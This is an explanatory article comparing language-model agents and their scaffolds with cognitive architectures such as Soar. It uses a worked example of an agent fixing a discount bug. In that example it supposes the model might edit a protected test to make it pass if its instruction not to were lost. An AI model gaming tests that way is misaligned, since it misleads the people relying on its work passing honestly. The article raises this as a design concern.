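# Language-Model Agents as Cognitive Architectures: The Model as Associative Component, the Scaffold as Memory and Executive Control

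## What a language-model agent consists of, and what the comparison with a mind claims

A language-model agent is a computer system in which an ordinary program repeatedly calls a language model to carry out a multi-step task, such as repairing software. The model produces text. The program around it, called a scaffold or harness, builds the model's input, runs the commands in its output, stores the results and determines when to call the model again. Since 2023, many authors have described these systems in terms from cognitive science, treating the model as a fast associative component and the scaffold as its working memory and executive control. They compare the whole system to a cognitive architecture, the kind of general blueprint for a mind that psychologists and AI researchers have been building for decades. How far the comparison holds depends on what the system does when it runs.

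### The model and the loop around it

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text. Given a text, it computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the text has *n* tokens, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the network computes P(*w*ₙ₊₁ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ). For example, after "I went to the", both "market" and "beach" get some probability. One run of the network, from input to probabilities, is called a forward pass. To generate a reply, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes.

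The network can process only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, covers both the input and the reply. The network also keeps nothing between calls, so a second call contains a trace of the first only if something outside the model puts it into the new input. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) calls language models stateless for this reason.

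The scaffold supplies the model's input. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold first assembles a prompt, the full input text, which contains general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change and, last, the user's request. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a command for the scaffold to run. If there is a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call.

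Every request therefore includes the whole history of the task. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth prompt contains 100,000 tokens, and the hundred prompts total about five million. The provider can reuse its earlier computation for the unchanged part of the prompt, which avoids most of the computation, but the context window still fills up. Codex handles this with compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the history with a much shorter substitute once the prompt passes a set length. Bolin reports that an early version used a summary that the model wrote on request.

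Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model's output determines what happens next. If a program repeatedly calls a model in a sequence that a programmer set in advance, the guide calls it a workflow. Even an agent usually runs under some fixed rules, such as a maximum number of rounds.

### A worked example: the failing test

Suppose an online shop gives 10 per cent off any order of ten items or more. Its programmers have written automatic tests, small programs that check whether the shop's software gives the right answers. One of them, `test_bulk_discount`, simulates an order of ten mugs at €3 each and checks that the total is €27. The software returns €30, so the test fails. A programmer tells an agent to make the failing test pass without changing any of the tests. The run might go as follows.

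| Step | What the model produced | What the scaffold did | What the system stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A command to run `test_bulk_discount` | Ran the test and captured the output: expected 27.00, got 30.00 | The command and its output, in the prompt |
| 2 | A command to open the file `pricing.py` | Read the file from disk | The file's text, in the prompt; it includes the condition `quantity > 10` |
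| 3 | A few words of reasoning (an order of exactly ten should qualify) and an edit to `quantity >= 10` | Wrote the edit to disk | The reasoning and the edit, in the prompt; the changed file, on disk |
| 4 | A command to run all of the shop's tests | Ran them; `test_bulk_discount` passed, but `test_invoice_total` now failed at a line in `invoice.py` that repeats the old condition | A very long test log, which takes the prompt past the length limit for compaction |
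| 5 | A summary, in reply to the scaffold's request for one: `pricing.py` corrected, `invoice.py` still has the old condition, tests off limits | Replaced the history in the prompt with the summary | The summary, in the prompt; the full history, only in a log on disk |
| 6 | An edit to `invoice.py`, a command to rerun all the tests, and a line for a notes file: "the discount rule is in two files" | Carried out all three; every test passed | The edit and the results, in the prompt; the changed file and the note, on disk |

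One further call yields a short message to the programmer with no command in it, and the loop stops.

The network is the same at step 6 as it was at step 1. Everything the run has changed is stored outside it, for different lengths of time. The prompt holds what the model can use at the next call, and compaction can remove most of it. The log on disk lasts longer. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps such a log apart from the context window, so that the harness can fetch any part of it later. If the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and continue from the last recorded event. The notes file may outlast the task. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes files that the model can create, read and update through tool calls, and that persist between sessions. If another programmer reports a discount error next month, a scaffold that loads the note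 would give the model the fact about the two files, even though the model's parameters contain no trace of this repair.

From step 5 on, the instruction to leave the tests alone reaches the model only because the summary includes it. If the summary had left it out and the scaffold had kept no separate copy, the model might well have edited the failing invoice test in its next reply, since that is a quick way to make a test pass.

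The example is small, but this kind of task is common. SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark for coding agents, consists of 500 software problems whose descriptions and tests people have checked by hand. Its maintainers also run a comparison in which every model works in the same minimal loop, with a command line and no special scaffold. An agent can evidently do this sort of work with very little around the model, and any account in which the scaffold controls the work has to allow for this.

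### What the psychological terms meant before language models

*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) defines a cognitive architecture as the memory systems, data representations, processes and interfaces that an intelligent agent uses whatever its task. ACT-R and Soar are two of the best-known examples. The contents of the memories change as the agent works and learns, but the structure stays fixed. *Symbolic architectures for cognition* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1989) likewise describes the architecture as the fixed structure within which a mind's processing takes place.

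*Working Memory* (Baddeley, 1992) defines working memory as a brain system that temporarily stores and manipulates the information people need for complex tasks such as understanding language, learning and reasoning. The usual example is mental arithmetic, in which people have to hold the digits in mind while operating on them. Working memory has a small capacity, and people quickly lose what they stop attending to.

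Executive control, or executive function, is the set of mental processes people need when acting automatically would be unwise, insufficient or impossible. Diamond (2013), in *Executive Functions*, names three core components: inhibition, working memory and cognitive flexibility, which is the ability to change one's approach when demands or rules change. A person needs inhibition to name the ink colour when the word "green" is printed in red. In the shop example, the nearest counterpart to inhibition would be whatever keeps the agent from editing the test.

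The definitions of working memory and executive function overlap. Diamond counts working memory among the executive functions, while Baddeley includes a "central executive", a system that controls attention, in working memory. A diagram of an agent with one box for memory and another for control separates the two more sharply than psychology does.

A scaffold also only partly fits the definition of an architecture. It stays fixed during a run and serves many different tasks, as an architecture should, but it is much less stable from one model to the next. Engineers at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so they added a step to the harness that reset the context. The later Claude Opus 4.5 no longer wrapped up early, which made the resets unnecessary. The resets compensated for one model's weakness, whereas Soar's memories and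 decision cycle are supposed to be more permanent.

### How the comparison arose in 2023

The comparison became popular with AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two programs built around OpenAI's GPT-4 in spring 2023. A user typed in a goal, and the program had the model break it into subtasks and work on them one at a time, sometimes by calling other software. The model also judged whether the last subtask had succeeded and which should come next. The first versions took only days to write and worked poorly, but commentators were more interested in where the method might lead. Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, argues in *On AutoGPT* that once a system can reliably complete larger subtasks, it can batch those together and repeat the process.

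Seth Herd, who had spent some twenty years studying how the brain produces executive function, put the comparison in psychological terms. His April 2023 post *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* described the model in these programs as a "central cognitive engine" inside a loop. He argued that the loop added executive function, reflective thought and episodic memory (the memory of particular past events), though by means quite unlike the brain's. Later that month he named such systems "language model cognitive architectures". On this view, a bare model resembles a person with excellent automatic command of language but no executive function or episodic memory. It corresponds roughly to System 1 in dual-process theories of thinking.

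A chatbot user has a goal, writes a prompt, judges the answer, and then either rephrases or moves on. Herd regards these as executive functions, which AutoGPT moved from the user to a script. The script called the model once to propose a subtask and again to assess the result. For episodic memory, the program searched text files from earlier steps for passages resembling the current situation and pasted them into the prompt. AutoGPT often got stuck in loops or strayed from its task, which Herd likened to the behaviour of people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, a brain region on which executive function depends.

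He thought the bare model probably had some limited form of executive function already, and that the line was hard to draw. Looking back after OpenAI had released o1, a model trained specially to reason step by step, he wrote that agents had progressed more slowly than he had expected, partly because models did not reason well in steps by default. People do not write down enough of their deliberate thinking for a model to learn the skill from ordinary text, so developers had to train for it. That training builds into the model part of what the scaffold was originally meant to add.

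Engineers still use terms from the comparison with a mind, but they haven't agreed on which parts of an agent the terms refer to. Anthropic uses "brain" for the model and its harness together, and "hands" for the tools and the environment where commands run. Herd placed the important boundary between the model and the script around it.

### Three claims in one comparison

Someone who calls an agent a cognitive architecture may be making any of three claims, which differ in strength. People often treat evidence for a weaker claim as if it supported a stronger one.

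On the design reading, cognitive architectures are a useful source of ideas for people who build agents. An example is the claim that it was sensible to give the shop's agent a notes file separate from its prompt, as Soar keeps long-term memory separate from working memory. Sumers and colleagues likewise use principles from the older architectures to guide the design of new agents. This is a claim about engineering, and researchers can test it by building agents with and without the borrowed feature.

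On the functional reading, parts of the agent play the same causal roles as the named parts of a cognitive architecture. For example, the prompt would play the role that working memory plays in Soar, because its contents determine the next step and each step changes them. Testing this requires tracing what affects what during a run. Comparisons of the prompt with a global workspace, a store whose contents many specialised processes can use at once, are usually functional claims.

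The psychological reading goes further and describes the combined system as one would describe a person: "After step 5 the agent remembered that `invoice.py` was still wrong, and it decided to correct that file and leave the test alone." *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, an early paper by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, comes close to this reading. It describes agents that pursue goals stored in readable text and argues that this architecture makes their behaviour predictable.

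The functional reading does not follow from the design reading. Suppose the engineers borrow the idea of episodic memory and add a component that writes an account of every failed repair to a file, but nothing from the file ever enters a later prompt. The borrowing may still have been worthwhile, since a programmer can read the file to find out what went wrong. But the component does not have the same function as episodic memory in Soar, where stored episodes can return to working memory and affect what the system does.

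Fan and Lan (2026) turn this point into a procedure in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, comparing ten older architectures with eight general agent frameworks and forty-two more specialised systems. To count as a match, two systems must have corresponding parts, a corresponding link by which one part acts on another, and at least one property of the original mechanism that survives in the new one. A shared term or a similar diagram is not enough. Fan and Lan score whether a system descends from an older architecture separately from how deep the match is, since a system may cite an architecture as its source and still offer only a similar-looking interface. Designers may also arrive at a comparable mechanism without borrowing it, which Fan and Lan think often happened. The individual scores are provisional because nobody has yet repeated the coding independently, but the distinction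 between where an idea came from and what the finished part does doesn't depend on them.

The psychological reading doesn't follow from the functional one either. Soar has a working memory in the sense the functional reading requires, because its designers built one, and programmers have used Soar to run robots and military simulations. A functional match between the shop's agent and Soar would show that the agent remembers as people do only if we add the premise that whatever plays the role of working memory in such an architecture remembers as people do. That premise would also imply that the robots running Soar have been remembering as people do for years, which may be true.

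Functionalists in the philosophy of mind, who hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, accept something like this premise, but they still have to say how closely the roles must match. The prompt in the shop example fills the role if that role is only to keep information available for the task and let it be changed. If the role includes effects that psychologists have measured in people, such as the rapid loss of unattended items and the interference between two tasks done at once, the description of the loop is not enough to show a match, and someone would have to run the experiments on agents. Those who think that remembering requires conscious experience or a living body will reject the premise however close the match. A failed functional comparison would not by itself refute the psychological reading, because an agent that matched no known architecture might still remember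 or decide in some way that neither Soar nor ACT-R describes.

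## The language model as a production system: Soar and the CoALA framework

Soar is a good test case for the functional reading because its documentation specifies what each part reads, what triggers it and what it changes. It is also the main model for Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents (CoALA), a framework that Sumers and colleagues posted in 2023 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. Their argument for comparing language models with Soar starts from production systems, which predate AI research.

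### Production systems

A production is a rule that pairs a condition with a change to make when the condition holds. In the oldest kind, both concern strings of symbols. The rule

XYZ → XWZ

allows anyone who finds Y between X and Z to replace it with W. In 1943 the logician Emil Post proposed treating logical systems in general this way, with formulas as strings and inferences as rewriting steps.

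A set of such rules fixes which strings are reachable from a given start, but it leaves open which rule to use when several apply. A procedure that settles this is called control flow. Sumers and colleagues illustrate it with a scheme of the mathematician Andrey Markov, in which a program tries the rules in order and applies the first one that fits, as far to the left as possible. Three rules are enough to divide a number by five, if strokes represent the number:

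1. `*|||||` → `|*`
2. `*` → `*`, then halt
3. (empty string) → `*`

If the input is eleven strokes, there is no star yet, so only rule 3 fits, and it puts a star at the front. Rule 1 then applies twice, each time removing five strokes after the star and writing one before it, which leaves `||*|`. Only one stroke now follows the star, so rule 1 no longer fits and rule 2 halts the program. The answer is two, remainder one. If rules 1 and 2 were in the opposite order, the program would halt as soon as the star appeared, before dividing.

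Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who were looking for a way to describe human problem solving, replaced the strings with facts about a situation. Their 1972 book *Human Problem Solving* includes a thermostat that consists of four productions, with temperatures in Fahrenheit:

- If the temperature is above 70° and below 72°, stop.
- If the temperature is below 32°, call for repairs and turn on the electric heater.
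- If the temperature is below 70° and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace.
- If the temperature is above 72° and the furnace is on, turn off the furnace.

The rules are easy to read and to change one at a time. They also show two problems that any larger system has to solve. At 30° with the furnace off, two rules match, and the system needs a way to choose whether to call for repairs, start the furnace or do both. At 75° with the furnace off, no rule matches. That is harmless in a thermostat, but an agent with thousands of rules will often have too many matches or none, and much of Soar's design handles those cases systematically.

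### How Soar makes a decision

Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, explains that Soar chooses among operators, which are things the agent could do, such as moving a block, adding two numbers or looking up a fact. Some rules propose operators, others compare them, and others carry out the one that Soar has selected. All the rules that match in a given phase fire in parallel, whereas many production systems pick one matching rule per cycle and fire it.

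In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) illustrate the cycle with a well-known puzzle. An agent has a 5-litre jug, a 3-litre jug and unlimited water, and has to get exactly 1 litre into one of the jugs. It can fill a jug, empty it, or pour from one to the other until the first is empty or the second is full.

In the input phase, Soar writes the current situation into working memory: both jugs are empty, and the goal is 1 litre. In the elaboration phase, proposal rules that match this situation might propose filling the large jug and filling the small one. Evaluation rules then create preferences about these proposals. A preference can rank one operator above another, rate an operator as the best or worst available, reject it, or give it a number that estimates future reward. Rules keep firing in waves until no new rule matches. A fixed procedure then reads the preferences and selects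 an operator. If it selects filling the small jug, that operator's rules update working memory in the application phase to show that the jug holds 3 litres. The output phase passes any commands to the agent's motors or other equipment, and the cycle starts again.

Proposals and preferences last only as long as the conditions that produced them. If a robot's rules propose moving forward because the path is clear, the proposal disappears when an obstacle comes into range, and no rule has to delete it. The changes Soar makes when it applies an operator last until something else changes them.

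Soar sets no limit on the number of elements in working memory, according to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*. Laird explains that Soar nonetheless keeps most of its knowledge elsewhere, because the computation needed to match rules against working memory rises steeply as that memory grows. Procedural memory holds the rules, semantic memory holds facts, and episodic memory holds snapshots of past situations, one for every decision. A rule retrieves something from semantic or episodic memory by placing a partial description in a buffer, and Soar returns the best match to working memory. Builders of language-model agents have a similar reason to keep notes outside the prompt, since every added token makes the next call more expensive.

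### Impasses and chunking

If the agent has no rule that compares filling the large jug with filling the small one, its preferences don't settle the choice. Soar then registers an impasse rather than picking at random. An impasse is a state in which the available knowledge is not enough to continue, and Laird lists three types: no operator is proposed, several are proposed but the preferences don't decide between them, or one stays selected because no rule can carry it out at once.

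Soar responds to an impasse by creating a substate, a separate workspace linked to the original state. Rules in the substate can read everything in the original state and can propose and select operators in the same way, but they can't send motor commands directly. For the jugs, such rules could work through what would happen after each possible first move. Filling the small jug first leads to a solution in four moves: fill it, pour it into the large jug, fill it again, and pour until the large jug is full, which leaves 1 litre in the small one. Filling the large jug first takes at least six moves. The substate therefore produces a preference for filling the small jug, which breaks the tie, and Soar deletes the substate. If another impasse occurs inside a substate, Soar creates another substate below it. Soar keeps reviewing the original decision throughout, so if somebody took the large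 jug away, the tie would disappear and Soar would continue.

Soar also learns from the episode through chunking. It traces the result of the substate back through the rules that produced it, collecting every fact in the original state that those rules tested. These facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. Here the new rule would be roughly "if the goal is 1 litre, a 5-litre and a 3-litre jug are both empty, and filling each is on offer, then prefer filling the 3-litre jug." The colour of the jugs would not appear in the rule even if working memory contained it, because the reasoning did not depend on it. When the agent next meets the same situation, the rule fires during elaboration, so there is no impasse and the agent does not have to repeat the reasoning.

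Soar uses chunking only when the decisions in the substate are deterministic. It doesn't chunk when it has used numeric preferences to make a choice, because the same reasoning might give a different result next time, and the new rule would make one outcome permanent. This restriction matters when comparing Soar with language models, whose output usually depends on random sampling.

### CoALA: the model as a set of probable productions

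Sumers and colleagues observe that a language model also changes strings. If X is the prompt and Y is a possible reply, the model's work has the form of a production:

X → X Y

A language model assigns a probability, P(Y | X), to each of the many replies Y that could follow a prompt X. Sumers and colleagues therefore describe it as a probabilistic production system. Each call draws one production from the distribution over replies.

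Prompting methods then become sequences of productions. Let Q be a question, O a passage retrieved from a database, A an answer and C a criticism of the answer. An ordinary call turns Q into QA. Retrieval first turns Q into QO, and the model extends this to QOA. In self-critique, the model turns Q into QA, then QAC, and then QACA′, where A′ is a revised answer. A programmer who inserts a passage or requests a criticism changes which replies are likely, much as Markov's ordering changes which rule applies. Sumers and colleagues therefore suggest that the controls researchers developed for production systems may also suit language models.

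That suggestion needs support from working agents, because a shared notation is weak evidence by itself: a word processor also turns one string into another. "Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents" offers a better practical argument in its account of why AI researchers lost interest in architectures like Soar. Those systems needed many rules written in advance and worked only where logical statements could describe the situation. A language model accepts any text and acquires its "productions" from training, but it lacks Soar's lasting memory and explicit decision procedure.

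CoALA describes an agent by its memories, its actions and its decision procedure. The memories have the same names as Soar's, but their contents differ. Working memory is a set of variables that persists between calls to the model. The scaffold builds each prompt from some of these variables, but others may never reach the model, such as a count of the steps so far. Episodic memory stores past experience, and semantic memory stores facts. Procedural memory includes both the model's parameters and the scaffold's code.

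External actions affect the world outside the agent, for example by moving a robot or sending a message. CoALA also defines three kinds of internal action. Retrieval copies information from long-term memory into working memory, reasoning uses the model to generate new contents for working memory from what is already there, and learning writes to long-term memory. In each cycle the agent may use retrieval and reasoning to propose actions, evaluate them and select one. It then executes the selected action, which is either an external action or a learning action.

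Sumers and colleagues apply the scheme to several early agents. SayCan, which controls a kitchen robot, scores the skills on a fixed list of 551, so it evaluates actions without needing to propose them. ReAct writes reasoning and then a single action, which it executes without comparing alternatives. Tree of Thoughts, a system for puzzles, generates several partial solutions, has the model grade them, and searches among the better ones. Voyager, which plays the game Minecraft, keeps a library of programs that have worked and retrieves them for later tasks.

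The scheme makes it easy to see how these agents differ, but an agent can fit it while leaving out most of what makes Soar distinctive. ReAct fits even though it has no evaluation, no selection and no long-term memory to write to. Fitting CoALA is therefore no evidence that an agent works as Soar does. The framework is mainly useful for design, because it draws attention to parts that a builder might add. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) recommends borrowing such parts more widely, from cognitive models and classical AI algorithms in general, and suggests voting procedures and game theory as sources for systems in which several agents work together.

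### The failing test in CoALA's terms

The repair of the shop's discount rule looks like this in CoALA's vocabulary.

| Step | Type of action | Effect on memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the failing test | External | The result enters working memory |
| 2. Open `pricing.py` | External, or retrieval if the file counts as part of the agent | The text enters working memory |
| 3. Reason and edit the condition | Reasoning, then external | The reasoning and the edit enter working memory |
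| 4. Run all the tests | External | A long log enters working memory |
| 5. Summarise the history | Reasoning | The summary replaces the history in working memory; the log on disk serves as episodic memory only if the agent can retrieve from it |
| 6. Edit `invoice.py`, rerun the tests, write a note | External, then learning | The results enter working memory; the note enters semantic memory |

Step 2 has two possible classifications because the border between an agent and its environment is unclear when both are software. Sumers and colleagues propose two tests. The first is controllability. Wikipedia belongs to the environment because other people can change it without warning, whereas an offline copy that only the agent can write to may count as its semantic memory. By this test the shop's shared files are external, and the notes file is internal as long as nobody else edits it. Similarly,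 they treat running code as internal on the agent's own virtual machine and external on an outside computer. The second test, coupling, helps settle whether two components form one agent. A prompt that proposes actions and a prompt that grades them are parts of one agent if each depends on the other, and might be two agents if each is useful alone. Sumers and colleagues add that builders may choose whichever framing suits their work, provided they use it consistently. This is reasonable advice for engineers but less satisfactory for the functional reading, because whether the agent retrieved something from memory or looked at the world then depends partly on who else has permission to edit a file.

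The table has no entries for evaluation or selection because at each step the model proposed one action and the scaffold executed it. To follow CoALA's full cycle, the scaffold could have requested three different repairs, had the model grade them and executed the best. When Sumers and colleagues surveyed the field, they found that most agents still proposed a single action, and considered richer decision procedures one of the most exciting directions for research.

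They also foresaw that better models might make such procedures unnecessary. They imagined a future "GPT-N" that lists the possible actions, simulates their consequences and keeps its long-term memory, all within one very long context. Its successor might do the same inside the network, without writing anything down. They thought these extreme cases unlikely in the near future but expected smaller steps, such as longer context windows that reduce the need for long-term memory. Models trained to reason before they answer are one such step. In the shop example, such a model might compare editing the condition with editing the test in its reasoning at step 3, before it outputs a command. Proposal, evaluation and selection would then all take place within a single reply, where the scaffold doesn't control them. An agent can therefore go through something like these stages when it runs, even if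 its code doesn't include them. Sumers and colleagues think that even if a network did everything internally, the framework might still help researchers decide what to look for inside it.

### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Both systems run the same general loop, in which the contents of working memory affect the next step and that step changes the contents of working memory. The first difference between them is in their rules.

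Soar's rules are separate, so a programmer who wants to know why the agent filled the small jug can find the rule responsible, read the conditions under which it will fire again, and delete it to see what changes. A language model has no list of rules. All its replies come from one learned distribution, which billions of parameters jointly determine. Sumers and colleagues regard this opacity, together with the randomness of sampling, as the main disadvantage of a language model compared with a traditional production system. We can describe what the model did in step 3 as "if an order of exactly ten fails the test, change `>` to `>=`", but nobody has shown that the network contains a rule with that condition.

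It isn't even clear how many productions a reply contains. Sumers and colleagues treat a whole reply as one, but the network generates it token by token. If Y consists of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₘ, then

P(Y | X) = P(*y*₁ | X) × P(*y*₂ | X, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₘ | X, *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁).

A 200-token reply could therefore be one production or 200. Soar doesn't have this ambiguity because its architecture defines what counts as a rule firing or a decision.

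Soar matches its rules in parallel, so all the operators they propose are in working memory at the same time, where other rules can compare them and reject one. A language model's computation is also highly parallel, but its alternatives exist only as probabilities, which are discarded once the software picks a token. Another process can examine alternative actions only if the model writes them out or the scaffold samples several replies, as Tree of Thoughts does.

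The two systems also update their memories differently. The production XYZ → XWZ can replace something in the middle of a string, while X → X Y only adds to the end. In the shop example, the prompt after step 3 still contains the original text of `pricing.py`, including `quantity > 10`, followed by the edit that made it out of date. The model has to infer from the order of events which version is current. Soar would withdraw any conclusion its elaboration rules had drawn from the old condition as soon as that condition changed. In an agent, only the scaffold can remove text from the prompt, and it usually does so because the prompt is too long, whether or not the text is still true.

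### Whether agents have impasses

A language model always has a production available, because the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens add up to one. Suppose that after step 4 the model gives almost equal probability to opening `invoice.py` and to opening the test file. Soar would treat a comparable situation as a tie and try to resolve it before acting. Ordinary sampling picks one and leaves no sign in the prompt that the choice was close.

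When no operator is available, Soar registers an impasse and starts looking for one. In a simple agent loop, a reply without a tool call ends the run, whether the model has finished the task or failed to come up with a next step. Soar also registers an impasse if an operator stays selected without making progress. Early AutoGPT, by contrast, could keep repeating itself because nothing in its script treated repetition as a problem.

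The failure of `test_invoice_total` in step 4 is closer to new input than to an impasse. An impasse is a failure to decide what to do next, but here the agent learned of a problem in the software and could go straight on to a sensible next step. An agent can write that it is unsure, and the model may then reason at greater length or ask the user, but this depends on what the model outputs at the time. In Soar, the architecture detects every impasse and always responds by opening a substate.

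A basic agent loop has no impasses, but a scaffold can add something similar. It could monitor the model's uncertainty, start a separate call with its own context when uncertainty is high, and bring back only the conclusion. Some systems do part of this. For example, KnowNo, which controls robots, asks a person for help when it is too uncertain about the next action.

### Whether anything corresponds to chunking

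The note in step 6, "the discount rule is in two files", is the shop agent's only lasting lesson. A chunk fires whenever its conditions match, but the note affects a later repair only if the scaffold loads it and the model uses it. In CoALA's terms, the note is a fact in semantic memory, while chunking adds to procedural memory.

Voyager's library is closer, because it stores programs that the agent can reuse without working them out again. But Voyager finds programs by comparing descriptions and has no procedure for deriving the exact conditions under which a program will work. Another option is to train the model further on its own successful runs. Sumers and colleagues mention XTX, an agent for text games that periodically trains a small language model on its best-scoring games. Like chunking, this training turns the results of slow exploration into fast responses, but it changes the model's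 whole output distribution at once and yields no separate rule that a programmer could inspect or delete.

Chunking's most important property is that it keeps the conditions a solution depended on. Suppose the shop's agent recorded the lesson "if a discount test fails, change `>` to `>=`". That would have worked in this case but would introduce an error wherever a discount should start above ten items. Soar avoids some errors of this kind by tracing which facts its reasoning used. A language model can write down its reasons, but they may not be the ones that produced the answer, and a second sample from the same prompt might have reached a different conclusion. By Laird's standard for Soar, a solution that depended on random sampling would not qualify for chunking.

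### How much of the older control systems developers have rebuilt

Soar, ACT-R and other architectures arose partly in separate research traditions, yet many of them share some arrangements of memory and control. If current agents lack one of these shared arrangements, that is some reason to think they would benefit from it. Fan and Lan, who stopped collecting sources on 26 July 2026, looked for such gaps in detail. The older architectures they examined include Soar, ACT-R and the belief–desire–intention model, in which an agent commits to plans and reconsiders them under set conditions. They also examined general frameworks, including LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenHands, which show where a developer could insert a control mechanism, and specialised systems, which show how far researchers have got in building particular mechanisms.

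Each match receives two codes. The letter E stands for the evidence that connects the old mechanism with the new one:

- E1: the newer work names the older architecture as the source of the mechanism.
- E2: the newer system has a corresponding structure of stored information and control.
- E3: it solves the same control problem through a different internal organisation.
- E4: the organisation is similar, but there is no evidence that anyone transferred it.

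These are types of relation, so E1 is no deeper than E4. The letter D stands for depth:

- D0: only the idea or the name is similar.
- D1: the system offers an operation that a program can call.
- D2: the relevant information and components exist explicitly.
- D3: a trigger automatically sets off the control action.
- D4: experience changes how the control works in future.

In the shop example, the restriction is at D2 if "tests off limits" is a line in the summary, because it is explicit but nothing enforces it. It reaches D3 and becomes a control law if the scaffold compares every edit with a list of protected files and blocks the forbidden ones. Fan and Lan think that in many of the gaps they found, the system already represents the right information, but that information doesn't control what happens next.

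Several language-model agent systems have counterparts to separate parts of Soar's chain from impasse to chunking. PALADIN classifies tool errors and looks up a recovery for each type, and AgentDebugX traces a failure to its cause before trying again. Shepherd can return a run to an earlier state and try another branch while preserving the original. AgentHER and Reflexion use failed attempts to change later behaviour.

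| Part of Soar | Closest newer systems | Code | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impasse and substate | PALADIN, AgentDebugX | E3/D3 | A protected workspace for recovery, and a safe way to turn the solution into a rule |
| Protection of the original state | Shepherd | E2/D3 | An impasse that opens the branch, and a defined form for the result |
| Chunking | AgentHER, Reflexion | E3/D4 | A link between the lesson and the particular impasse that it resolved |

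Nine of the ten older architectures have at least one mechanism that a newer system has rebuilt to D3 or D4. The exception is Hearsay-II, in which specialised programs worked on a shared record of partial solutions. Current agents can learn what to store in memory, recover from particular kinds of failure, choose which other agents to involve, build up reusable skills, allocate computing resources and act on their own uncertainty.

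What Fan and Lan did not find was certain combinations of mechanisms. Five are missing from the systems they reviewed:

- a single rule for memory that weighs how accessible an item is, how long it takes to retrieve and how useful it will be for the next action;
- Soar's chain from a classified impasse, through an isolated substate, to a reusable rule;
- competition between pieces of information for a small shared workspace, with the results affecting what gets in later;
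- a lasting commitment to a goal, with explicit conditions for reconsidering it and the power to change methods without changing the goal;
- one estimate of uncertainty that follows a decision through all its stages and determines how much effort it gets and when to interrupt or stop.

Their first list had a sixth item, a full procedure for selecting, checking and repairing skills, and for falling back on fresh planning if the repair fails. They removed it after finding that a system called GraSP already did all of this. The field moves fast, so other items may well be removed for the same reason.

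Fan and Lan attribute the gaps partly to how developers build agents. Older architectures usually specified the links between memory, failure and learning centrally, while modern frameworks combine replaceable components from different teams, so a memory component can't normally interrupt the one that schedules tools. Plans and lessons written in ordinary language also lack the fixed interpretation of a Soar condition, because their meaning depends on how the next call to the model interprets them. Finally, researchers find it easier to publish a better memory or scheduler than to measure how well ten components work together.

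All these codes are provisional because a single coder assigned them, with no inter-rater check. Fan and Lan have prepared materials for a second person to recode the D3 and D4 cases, and they acknowledge that different codes could change the list of gaps. The scores record the deepest example found, so they don't measure how common a mechanism is. A missing combination might also be useless. The general finding, that the parts exist separately and the links between them are rarer, deserves more trust than any individual code.

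### Language models inside Soar

Some researchers have reversed the arrangement and placed a language model inside Soar. In CogRec, a system for recommending films and other products (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Soar makes the decisions and, when it reaches an impasse, calls the model. In the paper's example, the impasse is a tie between one rule that favours *Dune* because of its genre and another that favours *The Godfather* because of its rating. The program turns the relevant contents of working memory into a prompt, including the user's tastes, the candidates and the reason for the impasse. The model has to choose a film and give numbered reasons.

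CogRec then converts the reply into a production. In another of the paper's examples, the model recommends *Blade Runner 2049* because the film is cyberpunk and the user likes that genre. CogRec generalizes this into a rule that proposes any candidate belonging to a genre the user likes. Soar can apply the rule next time without calling the model. Hu and colleagues report that CogRec was more accurate than competing recommenders on three public datasets.

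They call this learning chunking, but it lacks the safeguard that makes chunks reliable. The conditions come from the reasons the model wrote, and Soar has no record of the computation behind them. The rule in the example is also flawed, because with two cyberpunk films on the list it would propose both and produce another tie. CogRec does preserve Soar's control over when to ask for help, and people can read its rules.

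Yuan and colleagues use language models to write Soar's rules. One model translates a task description into productions, Soar runs them, and a second model reads the record of the run and suggests improvements. On water-jug puzzles, over 86 per cent of attempts produced working rules. The improved rules needed on average 1.98 times as many decision cycles as the best possible solution, and about a thousandth as many as the baseline methods. This is good evidence that running the rules helps a model to correct them, but weaker evidence that the method would work on unfamiliar tasks, because the models had access to a library that included official Soar examples for the same kind of puzzle.

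Lindes and Skiker (2025), in *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World*, propose controlling a household robot with a Soar agent that uses a language model as a translator and a source of general knowledge. A person in a kitchen might ask for "the knife" and mean the one they just used. The model would help turn such requests into symbols for Soar, which would check the model's replies against its stored knowledge of that kitchen or ask the person before acting. Lindes and Skiker tested three of the language problems separately with ChatGPT, but the group had done little to connect a model to the robot's agent.

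In all three designs, the model supplies knowledge and Soar's fixed procedure determines what to do with it. Laird, Wray and colleagues go further in *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration*. They suggest making a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, part of Soar's own learning and memory. It would train continuously on the agent's experience, unlike the unchanging network in the shop example.

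## The language model as System 1

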